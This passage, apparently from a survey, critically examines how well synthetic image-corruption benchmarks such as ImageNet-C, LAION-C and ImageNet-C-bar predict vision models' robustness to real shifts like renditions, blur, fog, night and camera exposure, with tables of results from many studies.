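In *SELECT*, Feuer, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of variety more directly by mixing ImageNet with OpenImages, another collection of labelled web photographs, while keeping the number of training images almost the same. With 100 classes, a network trained on 125,000 ImageNet images had 85.3% clean accuracy and averaged 40.6% on the shifted test sets. Training on 130,000 images, 38% of them from OpenImages, lowered clean accuracy to 82.5% but raised the shifted average to 43.1%. With 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images, using OpenImages for 28% of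 the data lowered clean accuracy from 74.5% to 69.1% and raised the shifted average from 30.7% to 31.8%.

The same study compared six complete training sets, each with 0.8 to 1.3 million images for ImageNet's classes. Two contain images that software chose from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for their similarity to ImageNet's photographs or class names. Two more contain images generated by Stable Diffusion. The average for natural shifts covers ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, and the average for synthetic shifts covers ImageNet-C and a style-transferred version of ImageNet.

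| Training images | Clean accuracy | Natural average | Synthetic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.9% | 33.4% | 23.0% |
| LAION, matched to ImageNet photographs | 59.6% | 23.2% | 12.5% |
| LAION, matched to class names | 55.7% | 26.0% | 13.3% |
| OpenImages | 42.3% | 21.8% | 9.4% |
| Generated from ImageNet photographs | 25.2% | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| Generated from class names | 23.7% | 10.1% | 3.3% |

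Across the six sets, the two averages have a correlation (r) of 0.97. But clean accuracy correlates just as closely with each of them, so the synthetic average adds little to what clean accuracy already predicts. The OpenImages model keeps more of its clean accuracy than the ImageNet model on natural shifts (52% compared with 43%), but less on synthetic shifts (22% compared with 30%). One likely reason is that the synthetic tests consist of altered ImageNet photographs, which favours a model trained on ImageNet.

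At the largest scale, the amount of data again seems less important than it first appears. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It measured how often a model misclassified an altered image after classifying the original correctly, and averaged this failure rate over six groups of tests. These include ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, colour changes and geometric patterns laid over the image.

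A tenfold increase in training images was associated with a failure rate 3.16 points lower. But larger models tend to have larger training sets, and when Zimmerli and colleagues fitted model size and training set size together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a model ten times larger. A DINOv2 model trained on 142 million carefully selected images had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it. The failure rate is an average over both synthetic and natural tests, so it can't show whether robustness to one carries over to the other. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those with more training data were almost always more robust, so more data may still help when models are otherwise similar.

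### Pretraining on Instagram and on the full ImageNet

The largest gain on a natural test may not reflect greater robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks that were pretrained on a larger dataset before training on the usual ImageNet. The larger dataset was either the full ImageNet, which has about ten times as many labelled images as the usual version, or the Instagram collection. Lower values are better in the error columns and for mCE, the mean corruption error.

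| Network | Clean error | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 63.9% | 2.2% |
| + full ImageNet | 22.4% | 65.8 | 62.8% | 11.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 20.7% | 66.7 | 57.5% | 10.2% |
| + Instagram | 17.8% | 51.7 | 24.2% | 45.4% |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix, no extra data | 20.1% | 44.5 | 47.9% | 11.5% |

Instagram pretraining cut the error on renditions by 33.3 points, more than three times as much as the best augmentation did. But people post many drawings, paintings and tattoos on Instagram, and nobody removed them from the training data. ImageNet-R may therefore be fairly similar to the model's training data. Taori and colleagues asked the Instagram dataset's creators how many renditions it contains. Without a count, they could not tell whether the model achieved this result after training on many renditions or hardly any.

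Pretraining on the full ImageNet is a partial control, because it adds many images but probably few renditions. It lowered the mCE by 10.9 points but the error on renditions by only 1.1, a much smaller improvement than the corruption results would have suggested. The comparison with Instagram pretraining is confounded, however, because the Instagram set is about 70 times larger and the two experiments used different networks.

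ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs, so exposure to renditions can't explain the rise from 10.2% to 45.4% on it. Much of that rise probably comes from higher clean accuracy, because ImageNet-A scores climb steeply once a model is better than ResNet-50.

Selecting a method by mCE would also have led to the wrong choice for renditions. DeepAugment with AugMix has a lower mCE than Instagram pretraining (44.5 against 51.7), but its error on renditions is nearly twice as high.

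The errors on individual corruptions fit the idea that Instagram training helped partly by exposing the model to images like the corrupted ones. This training lowered the error for contrast by 25 points, but for frosted glass and elastic stretching by only 7 each. People upload many photographs with poor contrast and few that look stretched or seen through frosted glass. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the small gain on frosted glass, since DeepAugment with AugMix lowered that error by 24 points. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody counted such images in the Instagram data.

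### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP's high effective robustness on natural shifts could come from the size of its dataset, its use of language, its training objective or the kinds of image it trained on. In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced it to the kinds of image, according to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). Models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness whether they learned from captions, learned from class labels or started with unlabelled images. A later study found that captions may still contribute something.

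That result did not show which property of the data mattered. An earlier study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the images most similar to the test sets from LAION and trained CLIP on the rest. CLIP still generalised well, so near-copies of the test images did not fully explain its performance. But the remaining data contained millions of sketches, paintings and cartoons, from which the model could have learned what those kinds of images look like.

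For the 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated the two kinds of image:

1. They started with about 200 million images, which remained after removing near-duplicates from a 400-million-image version of LAION.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, while renditions have flat or simplified texture. Collages and images that are mostly text count as ambiguous.
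3. They trained classifiers on these labels and set strict thresholds, so that about 98% of the images chosen for each group in a validation set belonged there.
4. They used the classifiers to build LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

The classifiers also show that renditions make up at least 7.9%, and perhaps 14%, of the LAION images, but only 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training images. Several test sets also mixed renditions with other images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues made versions without the misplaced images.

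They then trained the same CLIP network from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The natural column averages results on five test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and the rendition column averages results on seven, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
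| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on cleaned tests of renditions and did slightly better on natural images. On the original, uncleaned tests, the model trained only on natural images scored higher on renditions (22.0%), probably because some of the test images were ordinary photographs.

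The random set contains more than natural images and renditions, so it differs from the natural-only set in several ways at once. Strict filtering also discarded more than half of the natural images, perhaps including unusual ones that would have helped. The mixed sets largely avoid these problems because they replace natural images with renditions and keep the total number of images fixed. Accuracy on renditions more than doubled, and accuracy on natural images fell by about one point.

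The pattern held when Mayilvahanan and colleagues used smaller training sets, down to 4 million images. At every size, a model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on random LAION images. They expect the same for larger datasets, which seems reasonable, but they didn't test any.

Some learning carries over between the two kinds of image. A model trained on more natural images needs fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests. The model trained only on natural images scores 17.8%, which is well above chance, although the filter may have missed a few renditions.

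Renditions also explain only part of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the natural-only model had about as much effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION images. The variety of its training photographs may explain this. LAION could also contain many photographs like those in the three test sets, which filtering by style would not remove.

### Which accuracy should count as the baseline

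Shi and colleagues argued in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that ImageNet accuracy can be a misleading baseline for a model trained on other images. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy may understate how well it classifies the kinds of images it was trained on, which would make its accuracy on shifted images look surprisingly high.

In the 100-class experiment in *SELECT*, the network that lost less accuracy under the shifts also got fewer shifted images right. The network trained only on ImageNet scored 85.3% on ImageNet and 40.6% on average under the shifts, a drop of 44.7 points. The one trained only on OpenImages scored 67.7% and 37.2%, a drop of 30.5 points. The smaller drop makes the OpenImages network look much more robust, but it is mainly a result of the network's low accuracy on ImageNet, which is partly due to some of its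 classes having very few training images.

A fairer comparison would also use held-out images from OpenImages, the other training source. If the OpenImages network did much better on those than on ImageNet, its apparent robustness would partly result from testing it on images from a source it wasn't trained on.

This objection doesn't apply to every gain from extra data. Training on a mixture of ImageNet and OpenImages raised accuracy on the shifted images themselves from 40.6% to 43.1%, a gain that doesn't depend on the baseline. A different baseline would not reverse the LAION conclusion either, because the natural-only model did better than the random-data model on natural tests and far worse on renditions. The baseline matters much more for claims that one model is a few points above a line fitted to models with different training data.

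### LAION-C and corruptions that are rare online

Web data creates a similar problem for synthetic tests, because the web is full of blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images. They argue that a high ImageNet-C score no longer shows whether a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar corruptions, and they designed six distortions that should be very rare online:

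- **Mosaic** divides the image into tiles and replaces each with another picture of a similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping shapes, such as circles and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
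- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five strengths. Li and colleagues applied them to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which gives 131,040 test images. They set the highest strength so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

The LAION-C paper checked that its distortions were less familiar than ImageNet-C's by comparing the features that a CLIP network extracts from each set of images. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The paper also cites LAION-C's greater difficulty, but this is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity. At the strongest level, stickers cover 92% of the object on average, which would make the object hard to recognise even for a model trained on many such images.

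Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds each and had two seconds after each image to choose one of the 16 classes. The table gives some of the models' accuracy, averaged over the five strengths. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| Model or observer | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
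| EVA, giant | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| Large transformer, CLIP training | 57.8% | 52.6% | 68.2% | 49.8% | 98.6% | 55.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Base transformer, full ImageNet | 47.1% | 46.4% | 62.0% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 42.4% | 17.6% |
| Base transformer, CLIP training on LAION | 36.4% | 36.8% | 35.8% | 35.2% | 54.0% | 37.6% | 19.2% |
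| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

The best models did about as well as the best people on mosaics, glitches and lines, and much better on the other three distortions. Each person saw only two kinds of distortion, so the "best person" row combines the best results of several people. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%, and GPT-4o was tested on a subset of the images. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better.

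Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected distortions as well as familiar ones. The gap between ResNet-50 and the large transformers supports this, but the models differ in size and training method as well as data. The two base transformers in the table have similar clean accuracy (85.5% and 85.4%), yet the one trained on the full ImageNet beats the one trained on about two billion LAION images by 10.7 points. It also divides images into smaller patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, but it shows that training on billions of web images doesn't guarantee success on new distortions.

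Even EVA's lead may partly reflect training that resembled the test. Its average is about ten points higher than that of the large CLIP-trained transformer, and nearly all of the difference comes from shapes and stickers. EVA was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that this helps it recognise partly covered objects. BEiT-v2 was trained in a similar way and does well on stickers, but its larger version scores only 11.8% on geometric shapes, so this kind of training doesn't always help.

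Training a very large transformer on 336,000 ImageNet training images altered with LAION-C's six distortions raised its average accuracy on LAION-C from about 57% to 88%. Its accuracy on clean images in the 16 classes fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Anyone who compared the two versions without knowing their training data might think the second was far better at handling unfamiliar images.

ImageNet-C accuracy still predicts reasonably well how web-trained models rank on LAION-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both tests. However, both tests are synthetic, and more accurate models tend to do better on both, so this result is weak evidence about natural shifts.

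### Transfer, or exposure to both

A web-trained model can do well on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R because its training data may include both blurry photographs and cartoons, even if robustness to one kind of image does not transfer to the other. If a study compares such models with models trained only on ImageNet, broader training data can raise both scores and create a correlation between them, just as higher clean accuracy can.

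For renditions, exposure is clearly the larger part of the explanation. The LAION experiment changed the share of renditions and little else, and accuracy on renditions more than doubled. The evidence for corruptions is much weaker, since finding blurry images in LAION doesn't show how much they help. In Hesse and colleagues' comparison, vision-language models kept no more of their clean accuracy on ImageNet-C than similar standard networks did, so web training had not made that benchmark easy for them. The more severe corruptions may be too rare online to help much. A similar experiment for corruptions would have to remove corrupted images from the training data, which would be difficult for JPEG compression because so many web images are JPEGs.

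The clearest evidence of transfer comes from networks trained only on ImageNet. DeepAugment and AugMix improved results on renditions without adding renditions to the training data, so exposure to new renditions cannot explain the gain. For a web-trained model, high scores on both synthetic corruptions and natural shifts are useful to someone whose images resemble those tests, whatever produced the scores. But they are weak evidence of how the model will perform under a shift missing from its training data, and developers often don't publish enough about that data to show which shifts are missing.

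## Tests on photographs with real blur, fog, snow and darkness

A corruption suite should predict best when the natural shift degrades images in the same way, as with simulated blur and blurry photographs. The natural test sets in the large comparisons contain little blur, bad weather or darkness, so their weak correlations do not rule this out. In tests that match synthetic corruptions to real conditions, models rank in much the same order on both for blur and snow, but not for fog or night. Even for blur and snow, gains on real photographs tend to be much smaller than gains on synthetic ones.

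### Blur

Hendrycks and colleagues built a test set called Real Blurry Images by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry". It contains 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. The table compares ten networks' error rates on these photographs with their average error rates on ImageNet-C's four blur corruptions. The error rates are not divided by AlexNet's.

| Network | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blur | Gain, synthetic | Gain, real |
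|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% | – | – |
| + self-attention (CBAM) | 62% | 56.5% | 3 points | 2.2 points |
| + speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% | 3 points | 1.8 points |
| + style transfer | 61% | 56.7% | 4 points | 2.0 points |
| + full ImageNet | 59% | 54.8% | 6 points | 3.9 points |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% | 7 points | 4.4 points |
| + DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 10 points | 4.5 points |
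| + AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 11 points | 4.3 points |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 20 points | 7.0 points |
| + adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% | −9 points | −12.9 points |

Hendrycks and colleagues found that every change that lowered the error on synthetic blur also lowered it on real blur, and that adversarial training raised both errors. They called their results on real blur and on renditions "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks.

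The ranking of networks on synthetic blur carries over well to real blur, but most of the gain does not. Across the nine networks without adversarial training, the correlation (r) is 0.94 and a fitted straight line has a slope of 0.32, so each point gained on synthetic blur comes with about a third of a point on real blur. Including the adversarially trained network nearly doubles the slope, to 0.63, but that network gets 46% of clean images wrong, so its failure on blurry ones is weak evidence of what the other interventions do.

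The ResNet-152 row of the original table contains an error. It lists 67, 81, 66 and 74 for the four blurs, which average 72, but gives their mean as 58. The same four numbers appear elsewhere in the paper as scores divided by AlexNet's error. The paper gives both kinds of score for ResNet-50, and using those to convert the four numbers back produces an average of about 58. The stated mean and the slope are therefore right.

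Tests on synthetic blur also overstate the benefit of augmentation relative to other ways of improving a network. AugMix beats ResNet-152 by four points on synthetic blur but ties with it on real blur. ResNet-152 and the network pretrained on the full ImageNet kept nearly two thirds of their synthetic gain on real blur, while AugMix and DeepAugment, alone or together, kept between 35% and 45%.

The test has only 1,000 photographs, so small differences in error rate could be due to chance. If two networks disagree on a fifth of the photographs, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The seven-point gain from DeepAugment with AugMix is much larger than that, but the gains from self-attention, speckle noise and style transfer could each be chance.

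These photographs have no sharp versions for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of ResNet-50's 58.7% error is due to blur. Some may be hard for other reasons, such as an odd angle or a cluttered room, and a network unaffected by blur would still get those wrong.

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) allows a rough check on a larger collection, 8,900 photographs that blind people took with their phones to find out what the pictures showed. Paid workers marked which of 200 ImageNet categories appear in each photograph, and a model's answer counts as right if it matches any category marked. For 7,147 of the photographs, other workers had already noted flaws such as blur, darkness and poor framing.

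Bafghi and Gurari compared 90 models on ImageNet-C and on the flawed photographs. Each extra point of accuracy on synthetic blur came with 0.42 points of extra accuracy on the 2,528 blurred photographs, not far from the 0.32 on Flickr. The two slopes don't measure quite the same thing, because the 90 models differ widely in clean accuracy, and higher clean accuracy raises both scores. The slope for synthetic brightness and overexposed photographs was 0.69, based on only 320 photographs.

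The low slopes may partly reflect how little the real blur reduced accuracy, since a method that protects a model from blur can recover at most the accuracy lost to blur. Models were about 6 points less accurate on the blurred photographs than on those without flaws, whereas ImageNet-C's blurs raise ResNet-50's error from 24% to 65%.

The 6 points are probably an underestimate, though. Five workers judged each photograph, and only two votes were needed to label it flawed or to label it flawless. Given the sizes of the two groups, at least 2,000 photographs must be in both.

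### Do interventions help with real flaws?

Bafghi and Gurari concluded that robustness interventions provide no robustness on their photographs, but their own figures suggest a small benefit. They fitted a line to the models' accuracies and averaged each group's distance from it:

| Accuracy compared | Standard models | Models with interventions | Extra-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and all the phone photographs | −1.3 points | 0.1 points | 3.7 points |
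| Flawless and flawed phone photographs | −0.3 points | 0.04 points | 0.1 points |

Taori and colleagues fit their lines to standard models only. Bafghi and Gurari appear to have used all the models, since the three averages in each row sum to nearly zero when weighted by group size. Sixty of the 100 models have an intervention, so that group's average could hardly be far from the line. Measured from the standard models instead, the advantage in the first row is about 1.4 points for interventions and about 5.0 for extra data.

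Very little of this has to do with the flaws. The second row compares models' accuracy on flawed photographs, given their accuracy on flawless ones from the same source. There, interventions are only about 0.3 points ahead of standard models, and extra data does no better. Both seem to help with phone photographs in general rather than with blur or bad exposure, perhaps because phone photographs have unusual viewpoints.

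This is weak evidence that interventions don't help with blur in particular. Poor framing affects 3,755 of the 5,193 flawed photographs, and no corruption in ImageNet-C imitates it. The overlap between the flawed and flawless groups also shrinks any difference between them. The Flickr photographs are the better test of whether augmentation helps with blur, and DeepAugment with AugMix clearly helped on them.

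### Snow, fog and night on the road

Agnihotri and colleagues tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. They tested each model on Cityscapes scenes with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at the middle severity, and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

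The score is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area that either one covers, then averages over the classes. The correlations across models were:

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
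| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall result doesn't depend much on the choice of score. With two other common measures of segmentation accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. A model's worst result across the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its mean result did.

Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that synthetic corruptions are reliable enough for researchers to skip collecting photographs of real bad conditions. Their own correlations for fog and night are hard to reconcile with that. Simulated fog is a poor predictor of performance in real fog, and for unclear reasons simulated frost, which pastes a picture of frost over the scene, is a better one. Brightness is an odd counterpart to night, since ImageNet-C's version makes images lighter.

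The list of models includes 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) trained on Cityscapes. If these were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations would be about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow, −0.05 to 0.65 for fog and −0.13 to 0.60 for night. Snow is therefore probably a better proxy than fog, but the correlations for fog and night could be anywhere from zero to fairly strong. The results are also uncertain because only one severity was used. If the middle level of fog was too mild to separate good models from bad ones, thicker fog might have given a better ranking.

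The 0.759 has a different weakness, which is that it compares raw scores without adjusting for clean performance, the usual confounder. Let $s$, $n$ and $c$ stand for the synthetic, natural and clean scores. The correlation that remains between $s$ and $n$ after removing what $c$ predicts is

$$r_{sn\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sn} - r_{sc}\,r_{nc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{nc}^2)}}$$

Agnihotri and colleagues don't report the two correlations with clean performance. If both were 0.7, the adjusted correlation would be 0.53, and the synthetic test would still be informative. If both were 0.85, it would be only 0.13, and developers could learn almost as much from ordinary Cityscapes scores. Some correlation with clean performance is likely. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, found some correlation between segmentation models' clean performance and their worst result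 under corruption on another dataset, ADE20K. It also found that models with transformer backbones did slightly better on clean images and much better on corrupted ones, so the type of backbone could be raising several scores at once.

Even with a high adjusted correlation, models would still need testing on real scenes. The models differ in architecture, and none of the listed differences is a robustness intervention, so the study can't show whether training a model to handle synthetic snow would help it in real snow. All the real scenes also come from one driving dataset, recorded in regions similar to those in Cityscapes. Segmentation may also behave differently from classification, because it requires finding the edges of a car in fog rather than only detecting that a car is present. The correlation does support using synthetic corruptions to compare segmentation models first, before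 testing the best of them on real scenes.

### Darkness and exposure

For classifiers, the closest tests of darkness use a real camera to photograph a screen instead of real scenes. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed it with the ceiling lights on and off, varying the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. For their test set, ImageNet-ES, they photographed 1,000 source images from 200 classes at 27 manual settings and with automatic exposure. Many of the manual settings give images that are far too dark or too bright.

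The study has two conflicting results on DeepAugment with AugMix. In one experiment, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a small set of ImageNet photographs. Adding the two augmentations to simpler ones raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on the camera images from 50.4% to 49.1%. In the other, they tested a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained with both augmentations throughout. It classified 61.4% of the images at manual settings correctly, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With automatic exposure, the figures were 53.3% and 32.2%.

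The released network is better evidence of what the augmentations can do, because it was trained on the whole of ImageNet. The fine-tuning set matched the 1,000 source photographs of a separate validation split, which is very little data for learning to handle such varied distortions. However, Baek and colleagues list the released network as pretrained on the full ImageNet, while Hendrycks and colleagues report that pretraining and the augmentations as separate experiments. If the listing is correct, some of the gain may come from extra data.

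When Baek and colleagues replaced half of the fine-tuning images with camera versions, accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points on ImageNet-ES, which also consists of camera images, but changed by less than one point in either direction on ImageNet-C, which consists of synthetically corrupted images. Someone choosing a training method by its ImageNet-C score would have missed the improvement on camera images.

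A screen gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the room's lighting. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed printed images under six lighting conditions. With automatic exposure, the released network scored 36.2%, compared with 17.6% for ResNet-50. It also beat SwinV2-B, a transformer that scored 30.8% despite being five points more accurate on the original photographs, so clean accuracy can't explain the gain.

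The way the images were printed might. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, took 20 of the same source photographs and made their own prints, some small and some large, which they photographed at two zoom levels under five light intensities. They were mainly checking a method of choosing camera settings, but they also report each classifier's accuracy. These are the results with automatic exposure:

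| Prints | ResNet-50 | + DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 images | 11.7% | 26.0% | 9.0% |
| Small, not zoomed | 20.0% | 64.3% | 33.7% |
| Small, zoomed | 30.0% | 61.0% | 49.0% |
| Large, not zoomed | 70.0% | 71.0% | 86.3% |
| Large, zoomed | 71.3% | 71.7% | 84.7% |

The augmentations added 44 points with small prints and no zoom, but at most one point with large prints. They beat the larger network by about 31 points with the small prints and trailed it by about 15 with the large ones. Small prints lose fine detail and show more printing artefacts, and these augmentations help most with damaged texture. Much of the gain in the 2025 study may therefore have come from handling poor prints rather than poor light.

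Automatic exposure corrects for much of the change in light, so the manual settings are a better test of darkness. With large prints, the augmentations still raised ResNet-50's average accuracy across all 27 manual settings from 39.8% to 48.3% without zoom and from 41.0% to 49.5% with it. This suggests a real benefit on badly exposed images, even when the prints are good. ResNet-152 scored one or two points lower, but with 20 source photographs, each one accounts for five points, and a different 20 could easily change the order of the two networks.

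Yuan and colleagues also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of lighting. With automatic exposure, the ordinary ResNet-50 was right in six of the twelve cases (50.0%) and the augmented one in eight (66.7%).

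## Tests on corruptions left out of the benchmark

A training method can do well on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions and much less well on other synthetic corruptions. Since its gains can shrink from one set of altered images to another, it is less surprising that they often vanish on new photographs. In an extreme case, Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on one or a few corruptions, and the networks, with some exceptions, became robust only to those corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a milder version of this problem with broader augmentations. They also found a way to predict which corruptions an augmentation will help with.

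### Augmentations that look like corruptions

ImageNet-C's rules bar developers from training on its 15 corruptions, but an augmentation can produce very similar images without using them. Mintun and colleagues give the example of motion blur. AugMix sometimes overlays slightly shifted copies of a photograph, which smears it as if the camera had moved. To test the effect, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, using overlays of a single simple transformation for each network and no motion blur. Networks trained on geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better on motion-blurred images than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did no better.

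To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues needed a numerical description of a transformation. They took an ordinary trained network and used its last hidden layer, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$. A transformation $t$ changes those numbers, and its description is the average change over a sample of images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

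Two transformations count as similar if they change the network's features in similar ways, even if they alter different pixels.

An augmentation scheme produces many different transformations, so there are several ways to define its distance from a corruption. The obvious choice is to compare averages, but a broad scheme's average can be far from every corruption even if some of its images closely resemble one. Those few images can be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. They therefore used the minimal sample distance, which looks only at the closest match:

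$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

Here $p_a$ is the augmentation scheme, $A$ is a sample of 100,000 transformations drawn from it, and $p_c$ is the corruption, which varies a little from image to image.

They then trained a network on each subset of nine simple transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour, for a total of 512 schemes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the suite, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so closer schemes generally had lower error. The correlation was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and lowest for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

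Some of this correlation may come from variety, since a scheme with more kinds of transformation is more likely to include one similar to any given corruption and may also train a better network. Mintun and colleagues largely avoided this problem in another experiment by drawing all the transformations from AugMix. They sorted 100,000 of them by distance from CIFAR-10-C and trained networks on selected subsets. Training on about 100 of the closest was enough to beat ordinary AugMix, though by only about one point at most, while training on the most distant ones gave results around five points worse. Similarity therefore seems to matter in its own right.

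### How ImageNet-C-bar was built

If resemblance explains much of an augmentation's success, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second suite, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C):

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths that left the image recognisable to people.
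2. They sampled 100,000 candidate suites of ten corruptions, each at five strengths. An ordinary network's average error on each candidate had to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. They measured how far each candidate's corruptions were from their nearest neighbours in ImageNet-C.
4. They kept the ten corruptions that added most to this distance on average.

Stronger distortions tend to be further from those in the benchmark, so without matching for difficulty, the search might have just picked the hardest corruptions. Mintun and colleagues also fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed, so they did not select corruptions to make particular methods fail.

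The ten corruptions include several unusual kinds of noise, concentric waves, a checkerboard, bright sparkles and the rippled distortion of light passing through water.

### How much of the gain remains

The table gives error rates for ResNet-50s and each method's improvement over ordinary training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and AutoAugment applies a mixture of transformations that its developers tuned for accuracy on clean images.

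| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| ANT3x3 (chosen noise) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points |
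| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Every method loses part of its ImageNet-C gain on the new suite. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are almost tied on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its gain on the new suite, while AugMix keeps more than half. A developer using ImageNet-C alone would have had no reason to prefer AugMix. The gains in the last three rows are approximate because other teams trained those networks with different settings from the baseline's.

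Ordinary training does about equally well on both suites, as do five released models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, so the new suite is not simply harder. The five models' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points. The largest increase, from 38.1% to 39.2%, was for a network pretrained on Instagram images.

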